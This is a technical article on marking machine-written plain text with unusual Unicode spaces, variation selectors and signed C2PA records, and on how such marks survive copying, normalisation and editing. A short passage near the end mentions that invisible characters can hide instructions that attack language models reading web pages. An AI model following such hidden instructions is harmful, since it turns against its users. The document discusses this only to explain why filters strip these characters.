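To encode a byte, Innamark divides it by 4, writes down the remainder, and repeats with the quotient until it has four digits. The letter J has the code 74:

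```
74 = 4 × 18 + 2    digit 2    U+202F
18 = 4 ×  4 + 2    digit 2    U+202F
 4 = 4 ×  1 + 0    digit 0    U+2008
 1 = 4 ×  0 + 1    digit 1    U+2009
```

The least significant digit comes first, the reverse of the usual order. To recover the letter, the decoder multiplies the digits by 1, 4, 16 and 64 and adds the products: 2 + 8 + 0 + 64 = 74.

A one-byte tag precedes the message so that a program can decode the mark without knowing in advance which options the writer chose. Its bits show whether the message is compressed, whether its length is stated, and whether a checksum or a hash (a longer kind of checksum) accompanies it. Another bit indicates a private format, and three are spare. When no bits are set, the tag appears as four punctuation spaces.

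One copy of the message "John" thus takes 1 space for the separator, 4 for the tag and 16 for the four letters, or 21 in total. The encoder then starts again with another separator and continues until it has replaced every ordinary space. This is how the method copes with edits: a deleted word spoils one copy, but the decoder finds its place again at the next separator. The following Python version uses the default tag:

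```python
SEPARATOR = "\u2004"
DIGITS = "\u2008\u2009\u202F\u205F"     # 0, 1, 2, 3

def encode(message):
    marks = SEPARATOR
    for byte in b"\x00" + message.encode("utf-8"):   # tag first
        for _ in range(4):
            marks += DIGITS[byte % 4]
            byte //= 4
    return marks

def add_payload(text, message):
    marks = encode(message)
    if text.count(" ") < len(marks):
        raise ValueError("text too short for one copy")
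    result, i = "", 0
    for c in text:
        if c == " ":
            c = marks[i % len(marks)]
            i += 1
        result += c
    return result
```

The dissertation's pseudocode resets its counter between one copy of the mark and the next without writing a character, so an implementation that follows it exactly would delete a space and join two words. The dissertation's worked example avoids this error. It embeds "PhD", which needs 17 spaces, and puts the next separator in the eighteenth gap.

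Innamark's separator is U+2004, so the one-line Whitemark test also finds Innamark's marks in any excerpt that includes a separator. A developer who only wants to know whether a text is marked could therefore use this test for both, without first decoding the message.

Fraunhofer ISST, the German institute where Hellmeier worked, publishes a library for Innamark. According to the institute's documentation, *Watermarker*, the library fully supports only plain text files. Users can write their own code to replace the separator and the digits, but a provider who did so would have to tell others about the change before they could read its marks. German and international patent applications are pending, and the institute requires a patent licence in addition to the software licence. This is an obstacle because a marking convention works only if competing companies adopt it.

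The payload is not secret, which would be a serious weakness in steganography but is acceptable in a label, which is supposed to be readable. Hellmeier's 2025 study gave six language models a dummy Latin text with a hidden message, marked by each of ten methods, and asked whether it contained a watermark. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed Innamark, which made it the least conspicuous of the ten, while all six models noticed StegCloak, which uses zero-width characters. No model could read Innamark's message when told only the name of the method, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered it in full when given the source code. Both models have since had stronger successors.

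### How much text a message needs

Every byte costs four spaces, which makes long messages expensive:

| Mark | Spaces for one copy |
|---|---|
| Presence mark | 1 |
| A two-byte model number | 13 |
| "PhD" | 17 |
| "John" | 21 |
| "John" with a four-byte checksum (CRC-32) | 37 |
| "John" with a 32-byte hash (SHA3-256) | 149 |

An answer of 100 words has 99 spaces, which is enough for four complete copies of "John" or for one message of up to 23 bytes. Most single sentences are too short for either. The checksum and the hash help a program recognise a damaged message, but neither proves who wrote the mark, because anyone can compute them. Compression would make a short name like "John" longer, because the zlib format that Innamark uses adds six bytes of its own.

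A number from a public list takes less space than a name. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 models and fit into a 14-word sentence, even with the separator and tag. Somebody would have to maintain the list, though, and developers constantly release new models and versions.

For longer texts, Hellmeier measured capacity on a million English Wikipedia articles with an average length of 2,514 characters. The dissertation reports that Innamark could embed an average of 93 bits per article, or 0.04 bits per character. The unit must be wrong, because 93 bits take up just under 12 bytes, which would need only 53 spaces, or one every 47 characters, and English text has far more. If the figure is 93 bytes, the mark needs 4 × 93 + 5 = 377 spaces, or one every 6.7 characters, which is about average for English prose. The capacity is then 744 bits per article, or 0.30 bits per character.

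Even with the corrected figure, Innamark holds less than most competing methods. The dissertation's comparison ranks it ninth out of ten, and that ranking would stand if the same error affected all the methods. Four of the others can hold a message of any length because they add characters instead of replacing them. The added characters raise the character count and make the cursor appear to stick when someone moves through the text with the arrow keys. Innamark avoids both problems, but it increases the file size by about 750 bytes for an average article. Because it repeats the message to fill every gap, a four-letter name adds as much as a long message.

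Ninety-three bytes is enough space to name the provider, the model, its version and its base model, which is more than enough for keeping model output out of training data. A short text, such as a product review or a forum reply, may have room only for a presence mark or a number, so it might make sense for a provider to count the first separator alone as a presence mark.

### Where to add the mark

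The natural place to add the mark is the provider's own server, after the model has produced the text and before the provider sends it to the customer. Replacing the spaces there requires no change to the model and hardly any computation. It also marks the text that every customer receives, including the companies that matter most for training data, which generate thousands of web pages through the provider's programming interface (API).

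Software on the user's device could also add the mark. Sato and colleagues suggest a browser add-on that a school installs on its computers, so that teachers can recognise chatbot essays without the provider's cooperation. The add-on would miss text that students generate on other devices, such as their phones, and text that never passes through a browser. A better option is for a chat application to add the mark only when a user clicks its copy button. The text on screen would then stay unmarked, and the application could leave the mark out of code, but people who selected the text by hand would get an unmarked copy.

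A customer can also ask the model to write the mark. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, used a system prompt, an instruction given to the model before a conversation, to make it put a zero-width space (U+200B) after every word. Their detector reports a mark when the number of these characters, relative to the length of the text, exceeds a chosen threshold. They had academic reviewing in mind. Conference organisers could hide such an instruction in white type in a submitted manuscript, so that a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot would hand in a marked review. The method suits that purpose because the organisers don't control the chatbot. A provider can insert the characters without errors using a line of code, so it has little reason to spend compute on having the model generate thousands of them, when the model may leave some out.

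A developer could fine-tune a model on marked text until it produced the mark by default, though this is the most laborious route. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that this is possible. To help authors find out whether a company had trained on their work, the researchers placed sequences of invisible characters in documents and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. Given the first part of a sequence, the models reproduced the second part at a rate of more than 28% per document, even though only 40 documents, or 4% of the training set, contained the marks.

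That is a high rate for so few examples, but 28% is too low for a reliable label. A developer who marked all the training text would surely get a higher rate, but how much higher is uncertain, partly because Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that single invisible characters worked poorly, and so used groups of four. Whitemark uses single characters, although it puts one after every word.

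The mark can also increase the number of tokens. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) shows that look-alike letters make GPT-2's tokenizer break common words into rare pieces. Unusual spaces cause a similar problem because many tokenizers store a word and the ordinary space before it as a single token. With U+2004 in front, the same word takes at least two tokens, unless the developer adds new ones to the vocabulary. The model could need about twice as many steps to write an answer, and it would be writing in a form that was rare in its pretraining data.

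### Streaming, formatting and code

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Whitemark can mark streamed text because it handles each space separately. Sato and colleagues point out that NS-Watermark cannot, because it needs the whole text before it can decide where to put the bias. A server can also apply Whitemark to the raw bytes. In UTF-8 the byte 20 always means a space, so the server can replace it with E2 80 84 without waiting for the next piece.

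Innamark needs only a little more care during streaming. The server has to save its position in the message between pieces instead of starting again at the separator each time. It also can't check in advance whether the answer will be long enough for a complete copy, as the code above does, so a short answer may end in the middle of a name.

Formatting is a bigger problem. Chatbots generally write in Markdown, where "# " at the start of a line makes a heading and "- " makes a list item. Markdown recognises these only if an ordinary space or a tab follows the symbol. If Whitemark replaced every space, it would turn headings and lists into plain paragraphs with stray symbols. The program that writes the mark must either skip the spaces that are part of the Markdown syntax or run after the application has converted the Markdown for display.

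Program code should stay unmarked. Python, for example, rejects U+2004 between words of code as an invalid character. Markdown puts three backticks before and after a block of code, so the program can stop marking at the opening three and resume after the closing three. During streaming the backticks may arrive in separate pieces, so the program has to hold back the first until the next characters show what it is. Short commands inside a sentence usually have single backticks around them and need the same treatment. If the model omits the backticks, the program will mark the command, which may then fail when someone pastes it into a terminal.

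Structured output is text for another program to read. Its most common format, JSON, allows only four whitespace characters between elements, and U+2004 is not one of them. The mark would be legal inside a quoted value but would change that value, so a search for "New York" could fail. The provider normally knows when a customer has asked for JSON and can turn the mark off. Much of the text that companies generate in bulk and paste into web page templates would then be unmarked, unless they added the mark when building the page.

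The provider should also remove the mark from incoming text, because chat applications send earlier answers back to the model with each new question. If those answers still contain U+2004, they take up more tokens, and the model may start imitating the unusual spaces in both prose and code. Converting all five special spaces to ordinary ones would prevent this, but it would alter a French user's own narrow no-break spaces.

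### Models that other people run

None of the server-side methods cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs the model also runs the software around it, and can leave out the marking step, even unintentionally, by using a program that lacks it.

A developer who releases such a model could make the mark the default, either by training the model to write it or by changing the decoder, the small program that comes with the model and turns token numbers back into text. Changing the decoder is easier in principle. Tokenizers built with SentencePiece represent a space internally by a visible placeholder, which the decoder replaces with U+0020 at the end. Using U+2004 instead would take a one-character edit, add no tokens and need no training. But it would also mark code and JSON, so many operators would quickly change it back.

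An operator can avoid the mark by undoing the edit, replacing the spaces in the finished text, or preventing the model from choosing tokens that contain the mark. Someone running a spam operation would do so immediately. Marking by default would still catch text from people who aren't trying to hide anything and never look at the settings, and they may well produce a good share of the machine-written text on small business sites.

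Commercial providers present a weaker version of the same problem, because they can also omit the mark and have some reason to. *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption*, a position paper by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, argues that text watermarks offer providers only modest benefits when used solely to prevent misuse, and lists competitive risk among the barriers to adoption. A customer who dislikes odd spaces can move to a provider that doesn't use them. Providers have slightly more incentive to mark text so that it can be kept out of training data, because a provider that also trains models benefits from its own marks even if no competitor adds them.

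### Chinese and Japanese

Whitemark and Innamark work in Korean, which separates words with spaces, but Chinese and Japanese have almost no spaces for them to replace. Sato and colleagues propose Variantmark for those languages, which uses variation selectors that leave a Chinese character's appearance unchanged.

Variantmark attaches a selector to every other Chinese character. If it attached one to every character, a single selector would look like a mark, and ordinary text sometimes contains selectors too, for instance in personal names. The detector counts neighbouring pairs in which exactly one character has a selector, because a long alternating run is very unlikely to occur by accident.

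Sato and colleagues demonstrate this on a seven-character Japanese sentence. Four of the characters are Chinese, and the program attaches selectors to the first and third of those. The sentence looks the same but grows from 21 bytes to 29, because each selector takes four bytes.

Variantmark is harder to implement than Whitemark because the right selector differs from one character to the next. U+E0100 visibly changes the character for "mackerel" but, in the example, leaves the character for "taste" unchanged. The program therefore needs a table of harmless combinations and has to skip any character without one. Japanese phonetic letters can't be used either, so a children's story written mostly in them would offer few places for a mark. Sato and colleagues' experiments cover only Whitemark, so Variantmark's error rates are unknown.

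For languages without spaces, Li and colleagues instead use a language-specific program to find the word boundaries and insert their invisible characters there. This works for any text and needs no table of variants, but the program may need the next few characters to determine where a word ends, which delays streaming a little. Placing a simple presence mark after each comma and full stop could avoid the delay, but would leave short phrases unmarked.

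## Asking Unicode for dedicated characters, or hiding a signed record in old ones

A developer who finds U+2004 between all the words of a web page can be fairly sure that a program put it there, but not that the program was a language model. Unicode defines U+2004 only as a space of a certain width, and typesetting software may also use it. A dedicated character would remove this doubt because it would have only one meaning. Several people have proposed such characters since 2023, and the Unicode Consortium declined a formal request for two of them in 2025. An industry coalition has published a way to hide a much longer record in existing characters, which the consortium also objects to.

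### A separate alphabet for machines

In July 2023, Alistair Croll proposed in WIRED that AI systems write in their own alphabet. Its letters would look like ordinary ones but have different code points, so any program could tell a machine's "a" from a person's. Baytalsky, Gowrishetty and Katuin proposed a parallel character set in 2025.

Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, so the consortium could duplicate all 172,808 characters of version 18.0 for machine-generated text and still have more than half of the code points free. These duplicates would have some advantages over marked spaces. Even a single copied word would carry the mark, programs that tidy whitespace would not remove it, and Chinese and Japanese would need no special method.

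The linguist Mark Liberman objected that the alphabet is a trivially reversible substitution. For unaccented English letters, a table with 52 entries is enough to turn machine text back into ordinary text. He is right, but Whitemark is just as easy to reverse, and an open label has to be reversible to be useful, because a developer who decides to keep a good machine-written page will want to train on it in ordinary letters. Liberman's objection rules out the alphabet as a defence against people who want to hide that their text is machine-written, but not as a label for everybody else.

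The practical costs count for more. Unicode already contains several copies of the Latin alphabet, which mathematicians use in formulas where a bold or sans-serif letter has its own meaning. They give a good idea of how a machine alphabet would behave:

```
"cat", ordinary letters:         U+0063   U+0061   U+0074     3 bytes
"cat", mathematical sans-serif:  U+1D5BC  U+1D5BA  U+1D5CD   12 bytes
the same after NFKC:             U+0063   U+0061   U+0074     3 bytes
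```

New letters would probably take four bytes each as well, because nearly all the code points with shorter encodings are taken. A 1,000-word English article would grow from about 6,000 bytes to about 21,000, compared with 8,000 for Whitemark.

If the consortium gave the machine letters the same kind of compatibility mapping as the mathematical ones, NFKC normalisation would erase the mark, just as it erases U+2004. Without a mapping, the mark would survive, but a search for "cat" would miss the word in machine letters until search programs supported the second alphabet. Fonts would need the new letters too. Replacing only the space achieves much of the same result without requiring font updates.

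### Casper's request for two invisible characters

The AI researcher Stephen Casper asked the consortium for much less in *Watermark Symbols for AI Training Consent and Text Provenance* (2025, document L2/25-241). Casper proposed two invisible control characters, one to declare that an AI system had generated the text and the other to refuse consent to AI training on any text that contained it.

A provider would write the authorship character, and developers would have their own reasons to look for it, since it would help them control how much model output they train on. Human authors would write the refusal character, and developers who respected it would lose text that may be worth having, so compliance would depend on law or goodwill.

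The authorship character would have been a better presence mark than a borrowed space character in some respects. It would have no other use, so it would appear in text that shouldn't carry it only if someone had inserted it by mistake or in bad faith. It would add three or four bytes to a text, and programmers could exempt it by name in cleaning software.

The consortium's Script Encoding Working Group reviews requests for new characters. Kučera, Pournader and colleagues (2025) gave its answer to Casper in one paragraph of *Recommendations to UTC #185 (October 2025) on Script Proposals*, recommending no action. They regard the information as "higher-level markup", meaning it belongs in the format around the text. An HTML page, for example, declares its language in a tag rather than in the text itself.

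They also warned that control characters may break text processing, such as search and text shaping. A simple search for "cat" fails if an invisible character sits between the "c" and the "a". Shaping is the step that selects and joins letter forms, and in a script such as Arabic a stray character can separate two letters that should connect. This seems the weakest of their reasons, because a character placed at the end of a paragraph would be unlikely to cause either problem.

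Kučera and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several similar mechanisms, including the language tag U+E0001 and the interlinear annotation characters, U+FFF9 to U+FFFB. The annotation characters mark where a piece of text begins, where a note on it begins and where the note ends. The note might be the pronunciation of a Japanese word, printed in small type above it. If someone copies only part of the passage, one of the three characters may be lost, and a program can no longer tell the text from the note. A language tag has a similar weakness, because it applies to everything after it until another tag cancels it.

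A single authorship character would have the same trouble with scope. If a student pasted one marked paragraph into a ten-page essay, the character would show that a machine wrote something, but not which sentences. A pair of characters could mark the start and end, but this would fail if an editor deleted one of them. Whitemark largely avoids the problem because it marks every gap between words, so a program can detect where the marked passage starts and ends.

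A character for marking AI text would also keep its code point permanently, even if nobody adopted it. The working group noted, in reply to an unrelated suggestion, that the consortium's stability policy forbids moving a character once it is encoded. The abandoned language tag still has its code point.

The Unicode Technical Committee (UTC), which decides what goes into the standard, discussed the request in October 2025. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 185* (2025), the committee took no action on the characters. It asked Deborah Anderson, a member from the University of California at Berkeley, to draft an FAQ on the problems of exchanging metadata through invisible control characters. The minutes for April and July 2026 contain no entry on the FAQ, and the committee did not approve a character for either of Casper's purposes at those meetings.

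### How C2PA fits a record into plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a format for signed records of where a photograph, video or document came from. Plain text has no separate field for such a record, so version 2.3 of the C2PA specification includes a scheme for putting it among the characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the scheme and suggests that the EU's new duty to mark AI output may have made it urgent.

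The scheme relies on a coincidence of numbers. A byte has 256 possible values, and Unicode has 256 variation selectors, in one block of 16 and another of 240. Each value can therefore have a selector of its own:

```python
def to_selector(byte):
    if byte < 16:
        return chr(0xFE00 + byte)          # U+FE00 to U+FE0F
    return chr(0xE0100 + byte - 16)        # U+E0100 to U+E01EF
```

The letter J (code 74) becomes U+E013A, the selector at position 58 of the larger block. To recover the record, a program reverses the calculation for each selector and joins the bytes. C2PA chose variation selectors because software normally doesn't display them but copies and pastes them like ordinary text.

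Variation selectors take one character per byte instead of Innamark's four, and because they are added to the text, even a one-word answer could hold a complete record. But they make the file larger. Selectors in the small block take three bytes each in UTF-8 and the others take four, so a 2,000-byte record adds just under 8,000 bytes. That would more than double the size of a 1,000-word article, and its character count would include 2,000 invisible characters.

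### What the signature adds

Anyone can type U+2004, so someone could add it to a rival's article to make the article look machine-written, or to get developers to leave it out of their training data. The character itself can't prevent this, and neither could Casper's.

A digital signature links a record to both the company that signed it and the text it describes. The provider's software computes a hash of the visible text, a short number that changes if the text changes. It adds the hash to a record with other details, such as which program produced the text, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the company. The checker also hashes the text again and compares the result with the hash in the record. If someone has moved a genuine record to a different article, the hashes won't match.

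Unlike a bare character, the signature therefore shows who made the claim and whether the text has changed since. The signer's identity is valuable to a developer who needs to know which base model a text came from, because a false model name would defeat the purpose of checking.

A valid signature shows that the provider's system issued the text, but not that the system composed it. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat a paragraph from a human novelist word for word, the provider's software will attach a valid signature to the reply.

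A signature also doesn't prevent the record from being removed. A person can delete the selectors as easily as odd spaces, and may do so by accident, because the selectors form one run that a partial copy can miss. If someone corrects a comma in the visible text, the record stays readable but the hashes no longer match. A developer could still treat the record as a hint, but would have to decode it first. C2PA records also accompany human work, so a long run of selectors doesn't by itself mean that a machine wrote the text.

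Developers don't need signed records for ordinary filtering, because little is lost if a forged mark causes a pipeline to drop one human-written page out of billions. Signatures become worthwhile when people have more to gain from forging marks, for instance if marks affected search rankings or accusations against students.

A whitespace mark could also hold a signature if the text were long enough. Ed25519, a common type, takes 64 bytes. In Innamark's encoding that is 256 spaces, plus five for the separator and the tag, so the text would need at least 262 words even without a message. The certificate would not fit in most articles, so checkers would have to get the public keys from a published list. The provider would also have to compute the hash from the text with ordinary spaces, because writing the mark changes them.

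### Why the consortium objects to the record

Peter Constable, who represents Microsoft on the Unicode Technical Committee, and Joshua Hadley wrote their paper in January 2026 to prepare a discussion there. They accept that C2PA uses valid characters but call its use of them non-conformant. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* lists every valid combination of a character and a selector: the standardised ones, those for emoji, and registered variants of Chinese characters. The list does not include runs of selectors that encode a signed record.

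Constable and Hadley derive the rule from a definition in chapter 3 of the standard, which makes the description of selectors in chapter 23 binding, but they admit that chapter 23 doesn't explicitly mention conformance. A C2PA representative who attended the January meeting read the same text and considered the scheme conformant.

They also concede that the consortium's reply to Casper would not have adequately answered C2PA. That reply relied partly on damage to search and shaping, and C2PA recommends placing the record where it is unlikely to disturb either. The objection in principle remains that text with an embedded record is no longer plain text, and the committee took this view in January. The Unicode Consortium minutes also record concerns about fragility and security, and a recommendation to set up a formal liaison with C2PA.

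The committee then tightened the standard in two steps. In April it adopted formal definitions, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026). The proposal behind them, by Freytag and colleagues, defines a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a base and one selector. In a run of 2,000 selectors, at most the first can belong to such a sequence, and the other 1,999 are misplaced. If software displayed every misplaced selector, as the original proposal recommended, readers would see about a page of small boxes at the end of the article.

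Mark Davis of Google wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible. Markus Scherer, also of Google, replied that earlier drafts with stronger wording had run into too many difficult cases. Constable considered hidden metadata and the security risks of invisible characters separate issues, and thought the security issue was important but more complicated.

The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) describe notes that the committee added in July for version 18.0. Under these notes, software does not conform to the standard if it interprets misplaced selectors or unlisted two-character sequences in a way the standard does not sanction. If the notes had covered only misplaced selectors, C2PA could have scattered the record through the article, with one selector after each letter. Each pair would then have had the form of a proper sequence, and under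 the April proposal software would have kept the selectors invisible.

The consortium can't prevent anyone from using selectors in this way. Its influence comes from its members, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which write much of the software that displays text. If their browsers and operating systems start showing the selectors as boxes, a provider is unlikely to want to send them to paying customers.

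Whitemark and Innamark seem unaffected by the July wording because they use no selectors, and a three-per-em space between two words still functions as a space. Variantmark also appears to escape the wording as long as it uses only registered variants of Chinese characters. Liu and colleagues tested a zero-width space after every word, which would not have counted as misplaced under the list in the original April proposal because no two of the spaces are adjacent. That may change, since Scherer told the July meeting that further wording was planned for tag characters and for default ignorable characters generally, which include the zero-width space. Someone choosing a character today therefore has good reason to prefer a space with width.

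### Whether plain text should carry a mark at all

The options differ greatly in size and in their standing with Unicode:

| Mark on a 1,000-word English article | Bytes added | Standing with Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| U+2004 in every gap | About 2,000 | Existing space, no special meaning |
| Separate alphabet | About 15,000 | Not encoded |
| One authorship character | 3 or 4 | Request declined |
| C2PA record of 2,000 bytes | Just under 8,000 | Non-conformant |

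The main argument for a public standard is that it would help companies recognise their competitors' output. For this to work, other companies would have to adopt the standard, anyone would have to be able to check for the mark without a secret key or a licence, and cleaning programs would have to preserve it. Honest users would have little reason to remove the mark, since most wouldn't know it was there and many of those who did would have nothing to hide. Some would still remove it, such as a company that fears readers will think less of its product pages.

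The consortium objects that plain text works everywhere because it contains nothing but the text. Programs can search, compare and count it without checking for other data. If C2PA may add a record, other organisations can claim the same right, and every program that handles text will have to account for all of their records. Markup and file formats exist for this purpose, and they can show clearly which passage a label covers.

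Security concerns strengthen that argument. Constable pointed out in July that some techniques for marking plain text can also be used to attack language models, so programmers may strip the characters as a precaution. Hidden instructions and hidden labels use the same invisible characters, so a filter that removes one will often remove the other. A standard could ask filters to leave long runs of selectors in place, but those runs would be an obvious place for attackers to hide instructions.

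But moving the label into markup doesn't help with text that people copy from a chatbot into a web form, which is the case that matters most for training data. The consortium has good reasons to refuse new characters for this purpose, but it has not offered another solution. Its objections are also stronger against thousands of invisible characters than against a different space character between words, which displays as a space and contains no hidden message unless somebody varies the pattern.

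Providers could agree on such a space without asking Unicode. They would have to publish which character they use, that they write it in every gap outside code, and whether it marks only text that a machine composed or everything a machine outputs, including a person's own words with the spelling corrected. Unicode may not be the best place to negotiate this. Google, Meta and Microsoft were full members of its technical committee in July 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the membership list.

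## What survives copying, editing and publishing

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks a chatbot for a page about winter tyres, and the chatbot's provider marks the answer. The owner copies it into a Word document, emails it to a colleague for corrections and pastes the result into the shop's website, where a crawler later collects it. The mark survives most of these steps, but it is more likely to disappear when a program automatically cleans up the text or somebody rewrites it.

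### Copying between programs

Copying usually keeps the exact characters, because the clipboard stores text as code points. Sato and colleagues report that Whitemark survives copy and paste. Hellmeier and colleagues tested each space in common office programs on Windows, Linux and macOS. Plain text files kept all sixteen special spaces. Word files, PDFs made with Word, and emails all lost the no-break space and the four-per-em space, and the PDFs also lost the en space, the em space and the ideographic space. Microsoft Teams lost the no-break space but kept the four-per-em space. U+2004, the space Whitemark uses, survived in all five, with a reservation about PDF.

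The special spaces remain in a PDF file but may be lost when the text is extracted. When the researchers copied text from Adobe Acrobat Reader, some special spaces became ordinary ones, while PDF24 Reader kept them. A developer who trains on PDF files may therefore find or miss the same mark depending on the program that extracts the text. Only the Ogham space mark survived PDF without this problem, and it is visible to readers.

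In a second test, Hellmeier and colleagues used ten methods to hide a message in dummy text, pasted the text into each application, copied it back and tried to read the message. Innamark's message survived in Word, email, Teams, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and X, and in PDF with some viewers. No other method survived everywhere. Bold type and changes of font, size or colour did not damage any of the hidden messages. The messengers and social networks often trimmed spaces from the end of a text, which destroyed messages stored there. The results are encouraging for Whitemark too, since it uses one of Innamark's five characters, but they come from a single dummy text, and any of these companies could change its software.

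Zero-width characters are less predictable. StegCloak's message disappeared in Teams and PDF but survived in Word and email, whereas AITSteg, which also uses zero-width characters, failed in Word, email, PDF and X. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters survived text messaging between phones over SMS and its successor RCS, on both Android and iOS, while *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) treats the loss of invisible characters as a normal result of copying and pasting. These findings are compatible because each program seems to apply its own rules. After such a loss, the detector in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* could use only look-alike letters, and it needed about 2 characters of text to find the mark in English but 93 in Lao.

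A character that is invisible in one program may also be visible in another. Li and colleagues displayed 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that showed nothing. They warn that some of these could produce a symbol or a gap in other browsers or editors. An author who sees a strange box in a sentence will probably delete it.

Retyping destroys every mark of this kind, because the typist enters ordinary spaces. All ten methods failed that test. A screenshot has nearly the same effect, since it contains no characters, and text-recognition software normally puts ordinary spaces between the words. Hellmeier and colleagues think software could work out the original spaces from their widths, if the font and scan quality allowed it.

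### Normalisation, character by character

When the shop owner saves the page, the website's software may normalise the text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the procedure, and the consortium's character data determine what happens to each space:

| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| En quad, U+2000 | En space, U+2002 | U+0020 |
| Em quad, U+2001 | Em space, U+2003 | U+0020 |
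| No-break space, U+00A0 | Unchanged | U+0020 |
| U+2002 to U+200A, including U+2004 | Unchanged | U+0020 |
| Narrow no-break space, U+202F | Unchanged | U+0020 |
| Medium mathematical space, U+205F | Unchanged | U+0020 |
| Ideographic space, U+3000 | Unchanged | U+0020 |
| Zero-width space, U+200B | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner, U+200C and U+200D | Unchanged | Unchanged |
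| Word joiner, U+2060 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The two quads are the only spaces that NFC treats as duplicates of others. The Unicode Consortium's character list marks the figure space and the narrow no-break space as forbidding a line break. NFKC drops that property along with the width, so a number and its unit may end up on different lines.

NFKC erases Innamark's marks as well as Whitemark's, because it turns all five characters into the same ordinary space. Later versions of Unicode will not change this, because the consortium has guaranteed since version 4.1 that normalising a text gives the same result in every version that includes its characters.

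Web standards recommend NFC for all content, which helps both methods. The Unicode Consortium also warns programmers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it removes distinctions that may matter, such as by turning "i⁹" into "i9". A publishing system that follows this advice will leave U+2004 unchanged. Search engines often use stronger normalisation to match words, but they can apply it to their own index without altering the page. NFKC is a bigger threat inside the training pipeline, after the crawler has collected the text.

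Zero-width characters survive NFKC, but security filters target them. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) studies hidden instructions in web pages that a chatbot retrieves, and recommends removing zero-width characters and look-alikes from the text. Such a filter needs a separate rule for U+200B, because no normalisation form deletes it. Spaces with width are instead at risk from NFKC. Using both kinds of character would not protect a mark from thorough cleaning. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* reports that its mark disappeared in every language when a program mapped look-alikes back to ordinary letters and folded compatibility characters and whitespace.

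### Publishing the page

When a browser displays a web page, it merges each run of ordinary spaces, tabs and line breaks into one space. It does not merge U+2004 characters, so a marked page keeps all its marks on screen, and a visitor who copies a paragraph also copies the marks in it.

A publishing system may write the mark, U+2004, into the page source as the three bytes E2 80 84, as the numeric code `&#8196;` or as the named code `&emsp13;`. Browsers display all of these forms as the same space, but a detector that searches the raw file for the three bytes would miss the two codes. The detector should search only after a program has decoded the page into text, but before another program tidies the spacing.

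Some publishing systems tidy spacing automatically. HTML counts only five ASCII characters as whitespace, so a program that follows its definition leaves U+2004 in place. Many website tools are written in JavaScript, whose shorthand for "any whitespace" also covers U+2004 and the other spaces with width. If a plug-in uses that shorthand to replace every stretch of whitespace with one ordinary space, saving the text removes the whole mark. The owner might notice slightly narrower gaps, but no other change.

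Older systems can fail more visibly. The encoding Latin-1 has room for 256 characters, including the no-break space but none of Innamark's five. A program that converts marked text to Latin-1 must replace each of them, often with a question mark or an ordinary space. Question marks between all the words would soon prompt someone to repair the text, and the repair would remove the mark. Hellmeier and colleagues leave the effect of such conversions to future research.

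Many platforms automatically remove repeated spaces and spaces at either end of a text (Branchetti, 2023, *Testing Attacks on Structural Text Watermarking Techniques*). This hurts methods such as UniSpaCh, which adds extra spaces, more than Whitemark, which has exactly one space between words.

Code formatters, which lay out source code in a uniform style, matter less because a provider should leave code unmarked anyway, though they can still affect the comments and documentation around it. A formatter that rewraps a long comment may split it into words and rejoin them with ordinary spaces. ESLint, a widely used JavaScript checker, has a rule that reports irregular whitespace, including U+2004, so a programmer who pastes a marked comment may get a warning and replace the spaces.

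Hellmeier and colleagues tested office programs, messengers and social media, but not the systems that run most websites. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to filter web text. A provider could fill it with little effort by publishing a marked page with each of the popular systems, downloading the pages and checking which spaces are left.

### Editing a marked text

An editor will change some words and perhaps cut a paragraph. To measure how much editing a mark can survive, Hellmeier and colleagues hid a message in each of one million English Wikipedia articles, replaced one continuous block of text with a single letter, and tried to read the message again. They tested a short message, "John", and a long one of 455 characters.

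| Share of the article replaced | Innamark, "John" | StegCloak, "John" | Innamark, 455 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 88% | 1% |
| 30% | 81% | 68% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 48% | 0% |
| 70% | 63% | 28% | 0% |
| 90% | 34% | 8% | 0% |

StegCloak stores its message in one place, so its success rate falls almost exactly in proportion to the share of text replaced. Innamark repeats "John" every 21 spaces. An average article has about 377 spaces, enough for 17 complete copies, and replacing a tenth of the article in one block can damage at most three of them. The 14% failure rate in the first row therefore probably comes from very short articles, which have room for one copy or none.

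With nine tenths gone, the average article keeps about 38 spaces, divided at random between its beginning and its end. A whole copy survives only if at least 21 of them are at the beginning, because the end of the article contains an unfinished copy. This happens about 44% of the time. The measured 34% is a little lower, as expected from a collection with many shorter articles.

The result for the long message is weak evidence of how well Innamark survives editing, because most of the articles were presumably too short to hold the message. A message of 455 characters needs 1,825 spaces, which takes roughly 12,000 characters of English text, nearly five times the length of an average article. StegCloak, which adds characters and so has no such limit, did best with the long message, but it recovered only 34% after a tenth of the text was removed.

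A presence mark should do better than either message. In the same test, the 38 spaces left in an average article would all be U+2004, and Whitemark's detector needs only one. The detector would fail only if the remaining text contained no marked space, which could happen in an article of a sentence or two. Nobody ran this test on Whitemark, but this prediction follows directly from how its detector works.

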